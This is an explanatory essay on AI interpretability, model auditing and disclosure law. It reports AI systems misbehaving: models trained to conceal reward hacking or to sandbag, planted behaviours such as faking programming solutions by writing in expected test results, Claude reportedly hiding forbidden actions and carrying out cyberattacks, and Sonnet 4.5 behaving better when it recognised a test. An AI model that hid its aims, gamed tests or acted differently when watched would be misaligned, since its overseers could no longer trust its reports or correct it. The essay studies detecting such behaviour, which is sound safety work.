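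Google DeepMind's team was the first to change course, moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems in making advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, and said the shift had taken place over the previous year. The team would judge its progress by proxy tasks, such as extracting a model's secret word from its activations. These are tests that researchers can score now and that resemble what they eventually want to do. The team does not think it needs a nearly complete understanding of models to make a large difference.

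DeepMind had published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders earlier that year, and these were part of the background to the announcement. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, which he used as an example of simple steering being more useful than complicated methods. Such steering needs very little theory. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers took the activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and subtracted those on a similar prompt without that statement.

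Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later, on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what the company needs. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

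The other reasons concern what has worked. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this on models that people are using, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 only weeks away, Amodei's goal therefore still looks some distance off.

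Both teams had complete access to their companies' models, so secrecy did not hold them back. Their change of direction is weaker evidence that full explanation is impossible. A company facing urgent problems may postpone a long project that would eventually have succeeded, and DeepMind argues that partial understanding is enough, which could be true however hard full understanding turns out to be. The teams' earlier results, such as attribution graphs that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, are better evidence of the difficulty.

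### The argument over full explanation

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had already argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the original aim was a mistake. They wrote that a model with a terabyte of parameters probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when the answers weren't labeled A, B, C and D. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns of activity that correspond to broad concepts such as honesty, much as meteorologists study weather systems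 without following every molecule.

The argument from compression is strong for some of what a model contains. A language model has learned a vast number of separate facts, and no short description could include them all. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. The network that adds modulo 113 has hundreds of thousands of parameters, yet five terms are enough to closely describe its output. Even a very long explanation could be useful if people could look up the part they needed, just as engineers can work on a microprocessor without keeping every transistor in mind at once.

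Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full explanation in December 2025, days after DeepMind's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gave two main reasons. The first is that understanding the mechanism helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that behaves well may be honest, or it may be waiting for a chance to misbehave. Gao compared this to finding a fault in a program with a proper debugger instead of printing out occasional values. The second reason is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and researchers are more likely to know when a safety method will stop working if they understand why it works.

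DeepMind's team would reply that a long project without measurable tests can go wrong for years before anyone notices. Gao's own research partly answers this objection, because researchers can measure the size of the circuit that a task requires and try to reduce it. But the smallest circuits come from models far weaker than the ones that need monitoring, and nobody knows whether anyone can make circuits in capable models simple enough to read.

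Researchers can use the practical methods before that question is settled. They have used them to find a fault in Claude's training data and to help monitor the model, and nobody has yet done either with a complete explanation of a model. The methods are also open to Gao's second objection. If a future model represented its awareness of a test in a form that a verbaliser could not put into words, the explanations would stop mentioning tests. They would also stop if the model no longer recognised tests, so investigators would need another method to tell the two cases apart.

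## An audit in which teams had different access

Investigators of a commercial model don't know what there is to find, so they can't tell whether a method has missed something. An auditing game avoids this problem because one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and people who don't know what it is try to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades a model's answers, even in ways its developers don't want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, so that auditors couldn't find it just by asking. Four teams with different access investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

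The three successes are good evidence that people can discover an objective that a model is trained not to admit, but much weaker evidence about the effect of access. Teams also differ in skill and luck. If exactly one of the four was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

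Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that later auditors have adopted. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model may have learned to withhold information only when it writes as the assistant, so it can reveal that information when it writes as the user. This method doesn't require access to the activations, but it can't be used in an ordinary chat window.

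Auditors can't always detect a problem from a model's text alone. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game with models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AI agents can replace the human teams, and an agent can start each game with no memory of the last one. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2025 with the model from Marks's game. But one model is too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

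They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other, adapted from Marks and colleagues, used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

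Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. The researchers collected prompts that produced confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without the confessions, and trained on the rewritten answers. A stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to instil them and two ways to train against confessing produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which comes to 896 runs per set. Some of the results are:

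| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chat window | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | Control of the text format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Control of the text format | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | Control of the text format | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Parameters | 22.3% |

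In the three successful rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once. When the agent had to use the same tools without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that let the agent have the model continue raw text, the agent never tried it.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Steering towards honesty lowered success because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training.

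Some gains were large, although the averages don't show them. With chat alone, the agent detected one behaviour, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, in one of 16 runs on an easy model. With a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of governments, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 when it could write the start of the model's reply and use the helper's prompts.

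In the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder also found a highly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this feature but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and it usually missed the behaviour because it lacked a hypothesis that explained why the feature mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, a small model, to use such tools better. Which tools work best also depends on the target, since the auditor that read activations did best in Anthropic's tests of natural language autoencoders.

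All these flaws came from brief extra training on one subject, which may make them unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after such training. It inferred the subject much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company gives them the earlier version of the model. A flaw that develops gradually over a long training run might also leave a fainter trace.

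### What happened when Claude stopped suspecting a test

In 2025 Anthropic audited a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in safety tests but often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the low deception rates it saw were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune (2025).

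Anthropic's researchers could investigate further because they had the model's parameters and earlier versions saved during training. They compared which features were active at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. Both were active when the model read a series of emails that tested whether it would blackmail someone.

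The researchers then suppressed such features by steering. In its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, Anthropic gives two examples with the feature for fake content:

- The model had to train a content filter as accurately as possible, and could see real users' data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy.
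- The model ran a mine whose waste was contaminating a river. It normally said that this appeared to be a test and refused to continue. With the feature suppressed, it kept production as the priority even after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

Single conversations vary a lot, but across many of them suppression made unethical behaviour more common. Suppression never made Sonnet 4.5 worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so recognising tests was not the only reason for its good results.

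Suppressing a feature for fake content may have impaired Claude's judgement in other ways, since such a feature presumably also helps a model notice a forged email or an implausible instruction. Anthropic therefore also looked at behaviour without steering. Its researchers took ten responses to each of 100 invented test scenarios, using an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned being tested too often. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so it explains a small part of why the model behaved well in one response and badly in another.

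Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. Its researchers note that the effect need not involve elaborate deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

The study still gave Anthropic direct evidence, which Apollo's tests could not provide, that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the problem persists, as the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

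### Evidence left out of the public version

Companies also hold evidence that outsiders could understand immediately if they were allowed to see it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It concludes that severe misalignment that is both hidden and present throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this partly on experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its own tests, though the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

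The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the internal report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

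Here secrecy alone kept the public from a more accurate view. The examples already existed, and both Anthropic's staff and METR's reviewers could read them. The reviewers changed their minds without any new research. Their access was also limited, since they worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next study, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason, but the redactions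 leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

Access limited to a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

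On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send people to OpenAI: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these people can use saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible. Ai2 published similar material for Olmo 3, but only approved people can see OpenAI's.

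Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their company's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could be very useful to OpenAI without giving the public an independent check.

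The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff scrambled to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI had its models' parameters and could run any experiment on them, so its interest in Goodfire suggests that it lacked good enough methods, although companies also buy start-ups for their staff.

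The other organisations have described their terms in more detail. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions. The full version of the findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

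According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Under one condition, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

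Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She values such conversations because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

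Wider access would resolve these complaints, but it would not give the assessors a reliable test to run. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game the tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public partly so that researchers can develop better standards.

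METR had the same difficulty at Anthropic. Much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers from both organisations were very unsure what it meant. Outsiders need access to study an unreleased model, but once Goodfire's researchers have it, they will still have to work out how the model produces its behaviour, as OpenAI's own staff do.

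## Disclosure laws and what a government can order

METR, Apollo and the other outside assessors saw only what Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show them. A government can force a company to hand over information, but the result depends on whether the company knows the fact and has kept it private, could find it with existing methods, or cannot find it because nobody yet can. In the last case, an order to disclose the fact cannot succeed.

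### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since 2 August 2025, anyone releasing a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out this duty. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from.

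Developers already know nearly all of this. The odd item is "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". If "parameters" meant the weights, no developer could comply, because none can say what each of several billion numbers is for. The Act uses the same phrase in its list for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, where a parameter might be an applicant's income. The drafters probably meant something similar here.

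The public sees little of the documentation. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lets the AI Office request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks, and recipients must keep the information confidential (European Commission, 2025). The main document developers must publish is a summary of their training data, which under the Commission's template lists the largest sources, including the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. A newspaper could use the summary to check whether its site was a major source, but not to find out what the model learned from it.

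Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024). The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which for the larger Olmo 3 gives

6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

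or about a ninth of the threshold. Ai2 would therefore probably be exempt, yet it published far more than the Act demands of anyone, and its model remains unexplained.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can test models itself, order a company to withdraw one, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act specifically mentions access to source code, which would reveal little about a language model, but it also allows other technical means, which could include access to the parameters.

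*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives a separate right to people affected by certain decisions, such as a refusal of credit or a job. They can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to begin on 2 August 2026, though the EU has since postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

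A bank could meet this standard without knowing how its network computes a score. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar right in data-protection law, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that the credit company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which the company can find out by changing the data and recalculating the score. An adviser to the court had earlier read the right as covering "the reasons for a certain result", according to the research programme AlgoSoc. Recalculating the score gives a reason in one ordinary sense, because it identifies what made the difference, but it doesn't show how the network produced the result.

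### What American rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what they removed and why.

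The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the 15 days allowed for reporting start only when the developer discovers the deception, so a developer that never discovers it breaks no rule by not reporting it.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* notes that an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. A June 2026 order disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

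The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
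2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" do these things. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such audits, correctly notes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the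 accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence.

Even a strict auditor would check whether controls work as intended. It could confirm that a company runs monitors and responds to their alarms, but whether those monitors would catch a model that hides its aims is a research question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard levels of assurance to clarify what each audit can and cannot conclude. It also calls for investment in research on making AI systems easier to audit.

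### Which facts the rules can reach

The duties cover the three groups of facts very unevenly:

| Rule | Known to the developer | Findable with existing methods | Beyond current methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | Design, training methods, data sources | Results of any further tests | The purpose of each weight, if read literally |
| EU training summary | Main sources of data | Nothing required | Nothing required |
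| EU right to explanation | The system's role in a decision | Which facts about a person changed the result | Nothing required |
| SB 53 | Safety plans, incidents already discovered | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Deception that no monitor can detect |
| White House accord | Existing controls and what they have caught | How often the controls catch planted faults | Whether a model has well-hidden aims |

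Most of the duties concern the first group, where a law can work immediately. Such a law could, for instance, have required Anthropic to disclose the examples it withheld from its public risk report.

The second group deserves more attention. Lawmakers mostly ask for documents, but they could also require experiments, such as auditing games that test the company's own auditors. Research also adds facts to this group. For example, Anthropic can now estimate how often Claude recognises a test without mentioning it, which it could not do a few years ago. A company that has such a method but doesn't use it can no longer claim that the science isn't advanced enough.

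### An order to explain one answer

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. He mentions that his brother takes both without trouble. The assistant tells him it is safe, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. A regulator orders the company to explain why its model gave this answer.

The company could supply records of the conversation, the version of the model, the hidden instructions the model was following and any web pages it had read. It could also hand over complaints about similar answers and the results of any pre-release tests on drug questions. If these show that the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway, the regulator may not need to know anything else.

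The company could then run experiments. Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the company would repeat the conversation 1,000 times. Suppose the wrong answer appears in 30 runs, or 3%. When the company deletes the sentence about the brother and repeats the test, the wrong answer appears in only two runs. The company could truthfully report that mentioning the brother made the mistake about 15 times as likely. This is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice had in mind for credit scores.

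Researchers at the company could also make an attribution graph and steer the features that seem responsible. They might find that features for reassurance had weakened features for drug interactions. But attribution graphs often fail, so the regulator could not count on such a finding.

Nobody could fully explain how the model weighs a family anecdote against what it has learned about medicines. Without that explanation, the company can't guarantee that the model will answer correctly when someone mentions a sister and aspirin. The company could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would be poor evidence, like Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers.

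The regulator could still act without a full explanation. It could require the company to lower the error rate, add a separate check for drug interactions, or stop offering medical answers until it had fixed the problem. The AI Act gives the Commission some power to restrict or withdraw models. American officials would have to rely on older laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the Defense Production Act and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers among the most promising.

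### The case that opacity is political

A company could also respond to the order by sending the regulator every parameter in the model. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described a similar tactic, in which a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. He argued that credit scoring, search engine and finance companies keep their methods secret because secrecy gives them an advantage over customers, competitors and regulators, and that the law often helps them.

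AI companies hold back training data, test results and incident reports that anyone could understand, and Stanford's transparency index shows how much the amount withheld varies between companies. Pasquale called opacity "remediable incomprehensibility", which fits a secret that a court can order a company to reveal, but not the inner workings of a language model, for which the company has no explanation to reveal.

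Other critics think companies benefit from this ignorance. In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argue that describing deep learning as almost magical, accurate but beyond explanation, helps its makers avoid responsibility for the harm it does. The danger is real, but it comes from treating ignorance as an excuse. A company can truthfully say it doesn't know how its model reached an answer and still owe compensation for the harm that answer caused.

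Some laws already give companies a legal or financial reason to understand their own software. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that not understanding their own algorithms did not excuse them from giving rejected applicants specific reasons. New EU liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let a court presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company then has to prove otherwise.

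Joshua Kroll goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argues that people can always understand a system through its purpose, design and results, and that whoever deploys it has decided that it is fit for some use. That is a sound basis for holding companies responsible. But Kroll also writes that a system's mechanisms can always be examined and explained, and those of fully open language models can be examined but not yet explained. A model's results can also mislead people if it has a hidden back door.

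Companies also choose how much to spend on interpretability. Martin describes this as a business decision, in which a company has reason to move money towards more interpretable models only if that earns as much as making them more capable. By that test, companies will probably spend less than the public would want, since the public bears much of the risk. More money would very likely speed up the research but wouldn't guarantee success, since even the well-funded teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from pursuing full explanation.

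Nobody forces companies to deploy models they do not understand, and this is the hardest objection for them to answer. They might reply that doctors relied on experience and trials to use general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. But good test results are weaker evidence about a model than about a drug, because a model may detect that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in safety tests. Whether to release a model anyway is a decision about acceptable risk. Companies have even less excuse for using opaque models in credit scoring or bail decisions, since Rudin showed that interpretable models often perform just as well.

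### Public money for research

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei opposed laws that would require companies to inspect their models' internals. He argued that the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do, and proposed that companies instead disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Amodei has an obvious interest in avoiding such laws, but no existing inspection could certify a model as safe, so a government that wants such an inspection has to help develop it.

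In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists interpretability among its research priorities. The plan recommended a programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to work on interpretability, control and robustness, but did not include a budget.

DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its leaders reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that no technique worked for every purpose. Much of the work concerned explanations for users, who can find an explanation helpful even if it does not accurately describe how the network reached its decision.

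Other public programmes have paid for equipment and open models. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics read and change the activations of large open-weight models on shared computers. In 2025 it also committed $75 million to Ai2 for fully open models, and Nvidia added $77 million. In Britain, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project the same year with £15 million from public and private funders. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants, on subjects including interpretability.

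These sums are small by the industry's standards. The $5 billion or more that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire is over 500 times the Northeastern grant. Public funding alone also doesn't let academics study the internals of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because their makers keep the parameters private. Researchers need either the company's permission or a law that gives them access.
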